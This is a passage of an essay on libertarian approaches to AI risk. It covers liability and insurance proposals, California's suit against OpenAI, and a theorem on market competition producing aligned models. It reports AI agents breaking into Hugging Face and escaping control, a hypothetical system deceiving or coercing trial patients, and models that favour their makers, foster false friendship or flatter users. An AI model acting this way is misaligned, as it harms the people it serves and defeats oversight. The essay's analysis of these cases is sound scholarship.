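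That leaves a ban or payment in advance. Nozick thought that people who ban a risky act sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. Almost everyone else drives, the epileptic might never have hurt anyone, and taxis cost money, so the people made safer should compensate the epileptic for the disadvantage. However, he thought neighbours could stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but very dangerous process without compensating it for the lost profit, particularly if it had other profitable lines of business. An AI company that can go on selling its existing models looks much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic. Nozick's book therefore gives a libertarian reason to forbid the training run without compensating the company.

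The company could answer with two of Nozick's own concessions. He admitted that almost any act is normal under some description. The manufacturer is "earning a living", and an AI developer is writing software, as thousands of firms do. He also noted that people tolerate mines and trains because they are valuable, although they may put a passer-by at as much risk as Russian roulette with enough chambers. The company could argue that AI is valuable too, because it could help produce new medicines.

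The risk from advanced AI isn't reciprocal, which weakens the comparison with trains. Nozick discusses a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to impose ordinary risks of death on one another because each gains the same freedom in return. For example, someone who walks one day may drive the next. But only a few companies can impose a risk from advanced AI on eight billion people, most of whom will never be able to do anything comparable, and what those people get in return depends on how the company shares the benefits.

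Philosophers have criticized Nozick's theory of risk since soon after he published it. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called it "radically mistaken". Nozick meant the theory to help show how a minimal state could arise without violating rights, and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this attempt fails at every step. The judgment about the dangerous factory can hold even if both criticisms are right, because it rests on little more than a right of self-defence.

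### Rothbard: wait for an overt act

The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all, gave the developer much more freedom. Rothbard (1982) argues in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* that nobody may use force against another person until that person commits an overt act of aggression. Pointing a gun counts as one, but frowning, owning a weapon or making a vague threat does not. He quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who wrote that such an act "must be more than 'risky'" and must tend directly towards the crime.

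Rothbard would require the victim to prove in court, beyond reasonable doubt, that the defendant caused the harm. Most civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than false, which Rothbard thought was barely better than chance as a reason for coercion. He also required causation in the plain sense of "A hit B", so a statistical link between smoking and lung cancer would not be enough. If a judge is unsure, Rothbard would rather let an aggressor go than coerce an innocent person.

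By these standards, nobody may stop the training run, because the developer is running calculations on its own computers and a 1% chance of catastrophe is far from proof. A follower of Rothbard who wanted to intervene would have to argue that the company is already doing the equivalent of pointing a gun at everyone. That argument might be persuasive if the engineers thought disaster within the week was more likely than not, but it is hard to maintain at 1%.

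Rothbard defended this result by arguing that life is risky and the law cannot reduce risk overall, because protecting one person from danger only moves the burden to somebody else. If people could attack on suspicion, those who looked suspicious would be in more danger. This is a good argument about frowns, but it fails for the training run, where a ban deprives the company of profits and patients of some medicines but does not expose anybody else to a 1% chance of extinction. Rothbard would object that risk is subjective, so nobody can add it up or compare it. But the engineers' estimate concerns a single event that would happen to everyone, and we can see that fewer such events would be better without adding up people's feelings.

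His preference for letting aggressors go has the same weakness as trial and error, since it assumes that people survive each mistake.

Rothbard also held that people have an absolute right not to suffer pollution. Bryan Caplan's *Bet On It Book Club* points out that the hurdles he set for lawsuits "completely vitiated" this position in practice. Similarly, everyone would have an absolute right not to die in an AI disaster but no way to enforce it beforehand.

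### Friedman: no principle says where to stop

The million-chambered revolver comes from David Friedman, an economist and the son of Milton Friedman. Like Rothbard, he would abolish the state, but he doubts that rights can settle such cases. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, he writes that someone who takes off in a private plane has a small chance of going off course and crashing through a roof. If imposing any risk without consent violates rights, the pilot needs permission from every resident within a thousand miles. Even breathing out might require permission, since it sends carbon dioxide onto other people's land.

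Libertarians usually reply that only significant risks count, or that everyone tacitly accepts the small ones. Friedman answers that defenders of taxation can likewise say that taxes do no significant harm or that citizens have tacitly agreed to them. He concludes that rights alone cannot determine which risks people may impose, and he draws the line by asking which rules leave people best off, measured roughly by what they would pay for a change or pay to prevent it.

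By this reasoning, whether the developer may proceed depends on whether the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm. If the 1% estimate is right, the expected loss is 80 million lives, and the new medicines would have to be worth more than that. Friedman also says he would steal a hundred-dollar piece of equipment if that were the only way to stop an asteroid from killing everyone. Someone who agrees cannot reject every restriction on AI on the grounds that it violates the developer's property rights.

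Friedman can imagine a war in which conscription would be right, but he still opposes giving governments the power to conscript because he thinks they would use it far more often when they shouldn't. Libertarians could make the same practical argument against a power to stop AI research. The argument's strength depends on how likely the catastrophe is. It seems decisive if the chance is one in a billion, but if the chance is 1%, a government would have to misuse the power very badly to do as much expected harm as the catastrophe.

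### Liability in place of regulation

*Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) asks whether the common law, which judges develop case by case, handles imposed risks better than regulation does. Most libertarians think so, because liability makes a company take into account the harm it causes.

The economic argument for liability is that a company that must pay for accidents has a reason to find safeguards worth buying. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It is worth buying because it prevents $500 million of expected harm. To require the safeguard, a regulator would have to know that it exists, and a company usually knows more about its own product than any official does. Liability therefore handles Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge better than most rules do.

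Now suppose the company is worth only $5 billion. Bankruptcy limits what it can pay, so the safeguard saves it at most $25 million in expected payments, and it won't spend $50 million on it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, makes the problem worse for large risks, because a disaster that does damage worth ten times the company's value costs its owners no more than one that just bankrupts it.

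Victims must also find out who harmed them. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* puts the difficulty in a formula. Let G be what a wrongdoer gains by an act and p the chance of getting caught. If caught, the wrongdoer pays C to the victim, bears D in distress and disruption, and pays E for the investigation and trial. The act still looks profitable when

p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G.

If a wrongdoer stands to gain $10 million and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the gamble is profitable unless getting caught would cost at least $40 million. Ordinary compensation will often be less than that. With AI, the chance of getting caught may be low. If a criminal uses a modified open-weight model to empty bank accounts, the bank may never learn which model was used or who removed its safeguards. *Legal Issues in Pollution-Engendered Torts* describes a similar problem in pollution cases, where victims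 struggle to prove causation and identify a defendant.

A harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to sue over. In Nozick's example, a polluter costs every American 20 cents. The total is large, but no individual would hire a lawyer to recover 20 cents. Nozick suggested letting law firms sue on behalf of everyone and keep what people didn't claim, which resembles the modern class action. His suggestion might work for a chatbot that slightly overcharges millions of people.

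No such arrangement helps after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. The company's shareholders lose the same amount through liability whether a model causes $10 billion of damage and bankrupts the firm or kills everyone. Libertarians may reply that executives would die too. That gives executives a real incentive to prevent a catastrophe, but one out of proportion to the harm, because an executive who stands to gain a billion dollars would suffer only one of about eight billion deaths.

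### Repairs to liability

Compulsory insurance is the most familiar remedy for companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. The developer buys cover before it trains or releases a dangerous model, and the insurer charges careless companies more or refuses to cover them. Most countries already require drivers to have insurance. Nozick was uneasy about compulsory insurance because the state would punish uninsured people who had harmed nobody. He was equally uneasy about not requiring it, and asked, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?"

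Insurance also has limits. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the most the operators have to pay. Congress would decide what happens above that, so the public bears the risk of the worst accidents. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers including W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some corporate policies. A private market may therefore not appear on its own, and a law requiring insurance that nobody sells would in effect ban the activity.

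The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks a sudden AI takeover unlikely, proposed in *Foom Liability* (2023) that courts should charge extra for accidents that resemble the beginning of one. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself at runaway speed.) The damages would be

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ.

The developer would owe (M + H) × F^N in damages, where H is the harm, M is a fixed minimum, F is a number greater than one, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include the system improving itself, deceiving people, fighting its owners for control or stealing property, and its owners monitoring it negligently. If M is $1 million and F is 2, an accident that does $10 million of damage would cost the developer $11 million with no signs and $176 million with four. Developers would have a strong reason to avoid the features that frighten people most, and no official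 would need to approve their models. How well the formula works depends on the list of signs and the values of M and F, which somebody has to choose.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish or deter. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the developer would also pay for the risk of catastrophe. In one of his examples, a system running a drug trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. The patients' injuries are modest, but the incident shows that the system will override people's wishes to finish a task, and a stronger system with the same fault might do so on a vast scale.

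Suppose a court found that such conduct carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million. If only one in ten such acts leads to a lawsuit, the developer should pay $100 million each time, so that on average it pays for all ten. The injured patients might have lost $1 million. American courts would resist such an award because they usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. Weil wants legislatures and courts to relax these limits, hold developers strictly liable (liable even if they took reasonable care), and require insurance.

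His proposal would hold a company liable while it can still pay and a court can still order it to. But the proposal depends on warnings, and a system that behaves well until it can do irreversible harm would give no one grounds to sue beforehand. Large awards for near misses also give companies a reason to hide these incidents, so the proposal works better alongside a duty to report them, such as the one in SB 53. That duty is a mild form of regulation. Rothbard would reject punitive damages for near misses anyway, because they make the developer pay for a disaster that never happened.

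### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that AI could kill everyone. He argues that strict free-market principles require more than ordinary insurance. An insurer would sell cheap cover against the end of the world because it would never have to pay. Soares proposes that developers instead pay everyone they endanger, directly and in advance. He calls this "apocalypse insurance", although it is closer to buying permission. If people won't sell that permission at a price the developer can afford, he regards imposing the risk as a kind of theft.

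This is Nozick's rule of compensating everyone who bears a risk, applied to the whole planet. The bill is the probability of killing everyone, times the number of people, times the value of each life. With a 0.01% risk, 8 billion people and $1 million per life:

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $800 billion.

Each person would receive $100. The total rises in proportion to the probability and to the value of a life.

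| Chance of killing everyone | Payment per person at $1 million a life | Total at $1 million a life | Total at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $1 | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| 0.01% | $100 | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1% | $10,000 | $80 trillion | $800 trillion |

At the lower valuation, a company that expected to make $50 billion from a model could afford to impose a risk of about 1 in 160,000. The developer whose engineers put the risk at 1% would owe about two thirds of the world's annual output. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues found that the median researcher they surveyed gave a 5% chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. That figure covers every developer and many years, but a company that imposed a hundredth of that risk would still owe $4 trillion.

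The scheme also gives developers an incentive to do safety research. A developer that halved a 0.01% risk would save $400 billion, far more than any fine in SB 53.

Each input is open to dispute. American transport officials value a life at more than $13 million when they decide whether a safer road is worth building, but people in poorer countries would accept less money for the same risk because they have less. The calculation also assumes that the price of a risk rises in proportion to its probability. Many people would take $100 for a 0.01% chance of death, but few would take $500,000 for a 50% chance, so the table is too low for large risks. Soares would raise it further by counting everything that humanity's descendants might have achieved, which could put the price beyond what any company could pay at almost any probability.

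People who expect to benefit from the project would accept a smaller payment for bearing its risk. A patient with an incurable disease might ask for nothing, or even pay the developer to hurry. Other people would refuse any sum. If each person can refuse, a single holdout in eight billion can stop the project, as Friedman's homeowners could stop the plane. If people have to accept a standard payment, somebody is forcing the risk on the holdouts, even if the payment is called compensation. Nozick preferred real negotiation because nobody else can know what price a person would have accepted, but he conceded that the costs of negotiating could make it impracticable.

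Setting the probability is even harder. The figures in the table depend on it, and raising it from one in a million to 1% multiplies the bill by 10,000. The developer has an incentive to say it is zero. An insurer normally has a reason to be accurate, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk, but here it would pay nothing after the catastrophe. If a government agency set the probability, it could close any AI company by raising it, so the scheme would amount to a licensing system with a fee.

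Soares would like large prediction markets, in which people bet real money on what will happen, to set the premiums. Nobody could collect on a winning bet that humanity will go extinct, so the person making that bet has to be paid first. In 2017 Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. But the price of such a bet also reflects interest rates and the chance that the borrower won't repay, which would affect it far more than a 0.01% risk of extinction would. Markets might distinguish a 10% risk from a 50% risk, but that is of little practical use because no developer could afford the premium for either.

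Apocalypse insurance therefore works better as an argument than as a policy. It shows that a libertarian can object to dangerous AI development without giving up property rights or free exchange, because the developer takes something from others without paying for it. Soares himself doesn't expect any country to adopt it.

### Libertarians who want AI regulated

Soares would prefer people to enforce such payments without the state, by refusing to trade with companies that don't make them. Since no such arrangement exists, he supports an international shutdown of advanced AI development that states would enforce. He treats governments as a last resort and is not confident they would succeed.

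Other libertarians who expect AI to kill everyone want regulation because it would buy time for researchers to learn to control the technology. They don't have to believe that officials are wise, or that a government test would catch a dangerous system. They only have to believe that rules cause delay, which is what libertarians have always said. (It is no surprise that these libertarians tend to be gloomier than other supporters of AI regulation. A milder fear would not have overcome their dislike of it.)

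Libertarians who favor regulating AI already agree that governments spoil whatever they touch, so a better objection is that regulation could make survival more likely and still leave people worse off. Suppose that without regulation, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving advanced AI and would remain free if it did. With regulation, the chance of survival rises to 60%, but in half of those cases the government gains permanent control over everyone. The chance of surviving in freedom then falls from 40% to 30%. Whether to accept the trade depends on how much better life under permanent dictatorship is than no life at all, and on whether the figures are roughly right, which nobody has good evidence for.

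A hard-line libertarian can also doubt that voters would do better than markets. Careful voting benefits everyone else far more than the voter, so few people study the candidates' AI policies, just as few would volunteer to pay for AI safety. This is a good reason not to assume that governments will fix whatever markets get wrong, but it doesn't prove that the two fail equally. Governments have banned leaded petrol and restricted nuclear weapons, even though most voters never studied either.

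### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI raises some of these ideas in court. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing in July. Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance because its conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He defended the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

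The California Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and then tested them in a flawed environment. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A spokesperson for OpenAI told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. In an ordinary negligence case, it would be a weak defence that other laboratories have the same problem. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs then had them, because a whole industry can be careless.

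Libertarians could easily accept part of the suit. Misleading customers is a form of fraud, and breaking into somebody's computers is a trespass on their property. But Rothbard's theory has a gap here. He thought that an employer should not pay for wrongs that an employee commits without orders, and that only individuals can act, not corporations. If an AI agent resembles an employee, then on his view OpenAI owes nothing for an attack it didn't order, and the agent has no money to pay damages. If the agent is a tool, the people who switched it on are responsible, as they would be for a machine that crashed through a neighbour's fence. His theory gives sensible results only if agents are treated as tools, which becomes less natural as they make more of their own decisions.

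The nuisance claim goes further because it concerns harm that may happen in the future. Nozick could allow the claim, but Rothbard could allow it only where California can prove that an invasion of person or property has already occurred.

The suit is also an imperfect test of liability, because California is seeking civil penalties, the profits from the allegedly risky practices, and an order that OpenAI change how it works, but not compensation for victims. Florida's suit over ChatGPT is closer to the usual model. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is claiming damages for negligence and under strict liability, along with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and that the suit names OpenAI's chief executive personally, which would get around limited liability, at least for him.

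California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each loss of control, 80 of them would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, which would not deter a company of its size. If it counts each misled user, and there were a million, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

The complaint also illustrates how much liability depends on information the defendant holds. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with published blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. A court can compel a company to disclose more, but the process is slow.

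If California gets the order it wants, a judge will tell OpenAI how it must test its models, with penalties if it disobeys. For OpenAI, that would be hard to distinguish from regulation. Libertarians could still prefer the order because it would bind only a company that had broken the law, and would come after both sides had presented evidence. But the judge would have to decide which safeguards are adequate for models that even their developer struggles to control, with the same limited knowledge as any regulator.

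## When competition for users produces aligned behaviour

Customers, unlike judges and regulators, do not have to decide which safeguards are adequate. If an AI model serves them badly, they can stop paying for it and use another. People who expect the market to discipline AI companies usually have this argument in mind, and it has four premises:

1. Users notice when a model serves them badly.
2. They can switch to another model at little cost.
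3. Another provider offers something better.
4. Losing users hurts a company enough to make it change its model.

Switching looks easy at present. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of active users of AI chat assistants, found that more than four in five respondents used at least two assistants and more than half used at least three. Unlike a social network, a chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends use a different one. It is less clear from the survey whether users notice bad service. Average satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek fell between 3.78 and 3.80 on a five-point scale, which could mean that all three serve people equally well or that people can't tell which serves them better.

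The third premise is the most doubtful. If every model on sale favours its maker, a doctor who tires of a model that pushes one company's drugs can only switch to one that pushes another's. Collina and colleagues prove a theorem about this case, showing when a choice between biased models can be enough to produce aligned behaviour.

### The market alignment condition

The user, Alice, must choose an action a, such as which drug to prescribe. The outcome also depends on y, a fact she can't observe, such as what is wrong with the patient. Her utility u(a, y) lies between 0 and 1. Each of k providers has its own utility, U₁ to Uₖ, which also depends on a and y. The providers' models have information that would help Alice, but each provider wants to steer her towards the actions it prefers. The set-up extends "Bayesian persuasion", a 2011 model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow,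 in which an informed party decides in advance what it will reveal to somebody who then acts.

No provider's goal has to resemble Alice's. The market alignment condition requires only that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to hers. For every action a and every state of the world y,

−ε ≤ [w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c] − u(a, y) ≤ ε.

The weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. The constant c is included because adding the same number to every outcome's value doesn't change what anybody prefers. The error ε is the largest gap that remains, so ε = 0 means the average matches Alice's goal exactly.

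Collina and colleagues' example of the doctor shows how the condition can hold. Suppose three drug companies each offer a medical model. Each company wants patients to get better, but it also gains 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. For a patient whom drug C would help most, the utilities might be:

| Drug prescribed | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Company C | Average of the companies |
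|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Company A would rather see its own drug prescribed than the best one. But each drug is sold by exactly one company, so the average of the companies' utilities is always the doctor's utility plus 0.1. Setting c to −0.1 removes the difference, so ε is zero. If company C had no model on the market, nothing would offset the other two companies' bias against its drug.

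### Why no provider gains by serving the user badly

Collina and colleagues analyse several versions of the game. In the one with the fewest assumptions, Alice settles on a single provider:

1. Every provider releases a model whose behaviour is then fixed.
2. Alice works out how well she would do with each model over her usual run of cases, and picks the best one for her.
3. She consults that model and acts. Every provider then receives its utility, including the providers she did not pick.

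The last point suits the drug companies, which care what the doctor prescribes even if she uses a rival's model. A Nash equilibrium is a set of models from which no provider gains by changing its own model alone. Let V* be what Alice would get from a provider whose goal was exactly hers, and V what she gets in equilibrium. The theorem is that V is at least V* − 2ε in every equilibrium. The proof is short:

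1. Suppose that V is below V* − 2ε.
2. Any provider could instead release the model that a perfectly aligned provider would release. Alice would pick it, because V* is higher than V, and she would then act in the same way whichever provider had released it.
3. In equilibrium, no provider gains from this change. Each provider's utility with the aligned model is therefore no higher than its utility now.
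4. The same must hold for the weighted average of the providers' utilities.
5. That average is always within ε of Alice's utility minus c. With the aligned model it is at least V* − c − ε, and now it is at most V − c + ε.
6. So V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε, which gives V ≥ V* − 2ε and contradicts the first step.

If Alice does badly, the providers also do badly on average, so at least one of them would prefer her to have good advice and can win her over by giving it to her.

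Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, and each drug company's drug is best for one kind, second best for another and worst for the third. If company A had the only model, its model would recommend A's drug to every patient except those for whom it is the worst.

| Model the doctor uses | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's biased model | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
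| An honest model | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Companies B and C both gain by releasing an honest model, even though it will recommend drug A to a third of the patients. Biased advice from company A would hurt them more than honest advice does. The doctor's subscription is worth nothing in this game, so the theorem describes a different mechanism from the informal argument, in which companies behave well to keep customers.

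Collina and colleagues show that asking every model and combining the answers isn't enough for Alice unless the providers respond to one another. In their example, a judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions and the defence lawyer wants acquittals, and their goals add up exactly to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor says nothing, because a judge with no information will convict. The defence lawyer truthfully identifies every innocent defendant but also passes off half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is the most lying the judge will tolerate. The judge averages 5/3, although either lawyer could have given the judge 2 by telling the whole truth. Once each lawyer takes account of what the other might reveal, the judge gets the full 2 in equilibrium.

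### A bias that every provider shares

The drug companies' biases cancel because they point in different directions. Now suppose that every provider also gains 0.3 whenever Alice uses its model for longer than she needs to, perhaps because it sells advertisements. Every provider's utility includes this bonus, so the average does too, whatever the weights. The constant c can't remove it, because the bonus applies to some outcomes and not to others. The best choice is c = −0.15, which leaves the average 0.15 too high when Alice lingers and 0.15 too low when she doesn't.

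That leaves ε = 0.15, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to the full shared bias. If a perfectly aligned model would give Alice 0.8, the theorem guarantees her only 0.5. Adding more providers with the same motive would not improve this guarantee.

The loss can also occur in equilibrium. When Alice loses less than 0.3 by lingering, every provider prefers that she linger, so none gains by releasing a model that would lead her to leave sooner. If she knows about the bias, she can discount a model's advice to continue, but she can't recover facts that no model provides.

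A few providers with the opposite motive could restore the guarantee. Some companies might charge a flat monthly fee and pay for the computing themselves, so that each needless session costs them 0.1. If the companies that gain from long sessions have a total weight of 1/4 and the flat-fee companies have 3/4, the biases cancel, since 0.3 × 1/4 equals 0.1 × 3/4. A variety of motives helps Alice, so ten companies with the same business model may protect her less than two with different ones. In practice, a flat fee also gives a company reasons to keep its subscribers attached, so the motives may differ less than they seem to.

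Real models show both kinds of bias. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five companies with 660 prompts designed to elicit manipulation. The share of answers in which a model favoured its own developer's products ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. This is like the drug companies' bias, and some of it should cancel. But attempts to foster a false sense of friendship, which Kran and colleagues call "user retention", appeared in 77% of answers on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. All these models are now old, and other AI models did the scoring. The rates also can't be converted into a value of ε, because the prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour. They do suggest that trying to retain users this way was common to the whole market, although a user who disliked it could have avoided about half of it by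 choosing carefully.

Averaging should help more with mistakes that come from imprecise training, because independent errors tend to cancel. Collina and colleagues prove that, if each model's utility equals Alice's on average, k models meet the condition with probability at least 1 − δ when

k > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / 2ε².

With ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the formula gives 415 models. A well-chosen weighted average might need fewer models than the plain average the formula assumes. But a few companies make most of the leading models, and models trained on much of the same text by similar methods are unlikely to make independent errors. Kran and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to show similar rates of manipulation, so releasing more models doesn't necessarily add independent ones.

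### Tests on ethics, films and opinion polls

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of many models can match a person better than the best single model does. For the first test, they took 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and had a model rate each action from wrong to right. A prompt telling the model to answer as an everyday person with common sense represented the human user, and 100 rewordings of it represented imperfectly aligned AI systems. The best weighted average had an error about 52% lower than the best single system's.

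The "human" in this test was the same OpenAI model as the 100 AI systems, with a slightly different prompt. Any bias built into that model appears on both sides of the comparison, so the test could not have detected the kind of shared bias that most undermines the theorem.

In the second test, Collina and colleagues used the average ratings that real viewers had given to films in the MovieLens dataset, and again created 100 systems by rewording a prompt. The best weighted combination of systems beat the best single system by 71% when the weights had to add up to 1, and by 75% without that restriction. An average with equal weights did worse than the best single system, so the result depends on finding good weights, which the researchers did using the human ratings. This matters less for the theorem, because the weights appear only in the proof and nobody in the market has to know them.

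In a third test, they used nine language models' answers to American opinion surveys to try to reproduce individual respondents' answers. Weighted combinations again beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

These tests measured average squared error, while ε is the largest error over all outcomes. If the weighted average is exactly right on 99 questions and wrong by 0.5 on the hundredth, the mean squared error is only 0.0025. But ε is 0.5, so the guarantee allows a loss of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. Collina and colleagues point out that the proof needs the error to be small only for outcomes that would arise in equilibrium or with the aligned model. That narrows the gap between the tests and the theorem, but a gap remains because no test measured the error on those outcomes in a real market.

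A more basic difficulty is that the tests treat a model's answers as its provider's goals. The makers of the nine models in the survey test may have had no preference about how respondents should answer. The results therefore support the idea that a mixture of models with different errors can resemble a person, but they provide little evidence about whether the commercial aims of actual AI companies would average out to the aims of their users.

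Collina and colleagues also simulated the game, with up to six providers and small tables of actions and states. Each provider began with the model it would release if it had no rivals, and Alice picked the best of these. The other providers then took turns offering a model that both they and Alice would prefer, until none could. Alice always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, as she must if the proof is correct. Usually she did better, but in some cases she got exactly the guaranteed minimum even though ε was above zero, so nobody can prove a stronger guarantee from the same condition. Adding a second provider brought a significant gain in most cases, which is encouraging for a market with only a few leading companies.

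### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that Alice knows how each model behaves, works out what she can expect from it, and weighs its advice correctly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that real users resemble her. It found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the users described deception or something illegal. The Decoder reported that even the least flattering of the 11 approved far more often than people did. Switching between these models would therefore not have given a user as little flattery as other people would.

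Users may not want to switch anyway. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that had been told to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. People would be expected to prefer flattery to a model told to find fault, and a balanced model might have done better. But the preference was just as strong in a second experiment, where 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute described on an online forum and the critical answer matched the forum's top-voted verdict.

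Participants called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, so many of them thought they had received an outside opinion. A libertarian could argue that people are entitled to enjoy flattery and that a company which supplies it is giving them what they want, but this argument works only if people know what they are getting. If flattery brings users back, competition also gives companies a reason to supply more of it, and training models to win people's approval will tend to produce it.

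Some people do see through flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which flattery combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust, because users found it inauthentic or manipulative. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with the forum disputes, a chummy tone shrank the flattering model's advantage in getting people to return. Users seem to catch clumsy flattery better than smooth flattery.

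Collina and colleagues have a second theorem for a less rational Alice, who tends to pick better actions but doesn't always, and who honestly reports her beliefs as she talks to every model. The theorem covers random mistakes but not a steady taste for flattery, which pushes all her choices in the same direction. It may also require very long conversations. If Alice has ten possible actions and wants 95% confidence that her estimate of each one's value is within 0.1, the formula gives about 600 trillion rounds. That is a worst case, and real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't show how many fewer.

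Another assumption is that a provider cannot change its model after Alice has picked it. This fits open-weight models best, since a company can't alter a copy that somebody has already downloaded. A company that runs its own model can win users with an excellent version and later replace it with one that serves the company better. The risk of losing those users would restrain it only to the extent that they notice the change. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents which remember and adapt would need a different kind of analysis, one that doesn't assume providers commit to a fixed model.

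The theorem also describes what happens at equilibrium, which a real market may not reach. Finding an equilibrium is computationally hard even in simpler games of persuasion. The providers in the small simulations reached one by taking turns improving their offers, but real companies revise their models every few months while their rivals, users and technology are changing. The proof also assumes that each company acts alone, but companies could agree, openly or tacitly, not to compete by offering more honest models. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which analyses a single misaligned AI with no rivals, warns that broad claims about equilibrium are delicate when several parties are trying to persuade the same person.

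The theorem assumes that providers care only about what Alice does, not about revenue. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) has a more commercial set-up, in which companies choose how much computing to spend on each answer and their payoff depends on their market share. Adding a fixed fee for the provider that Alice picks would strengthen the theorem, because in step 3 of the proof, a provider she hadn't picked would gain the fee as well as the better outcome by releasing the aligned model. The problems come from revenue that depends on how she uses the model, such as advertising or a charge for every word it writes, and from any extra cost of running an aligned model. All providers are likely to face these in much the same way, which makes them shared biases.

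Competition may also reduce the variety that the condition depends on. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) reviews earlier models of such markets, including one from 2024 in which AI companies in equilibrium drift towards producing similar content, although stronger competition can counteract the drift. If providers' goals converged in the same way, the weighted averages would cover a narrower range and include fewer users' goals. Srinivasan's observation that rival models are becoming equally capable supports applying the theorem, which needs providers that can match one another's advice, but the condition would be harder to meet if the models' goals were also becoming more alike.

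Even if every assumption holds, only Alice's utility counts. The patients count only as far as the doctor cares about them, and the buyer of a car with faulty brakes doesn't count at all.

The theorem is still not an argument for Thesis A. Collina and colleagues end by asking how to test or audit whether a market meets the condition, and what "regulatory and economic incentives" would lead companies to aim for it. A rule against charging by the hour might lower ε more than adding ten providers would.

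### Many users with different goals

One Alice can stand for many users only if they all want the same thing. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) instead assume that each user has her own goal and that providers care about what all the users do. The results depend on whether a provider can give each user a different model, as with a chatbot that has a memory, or has to give everyone the same one, as with downloaded weights or anonymous access.

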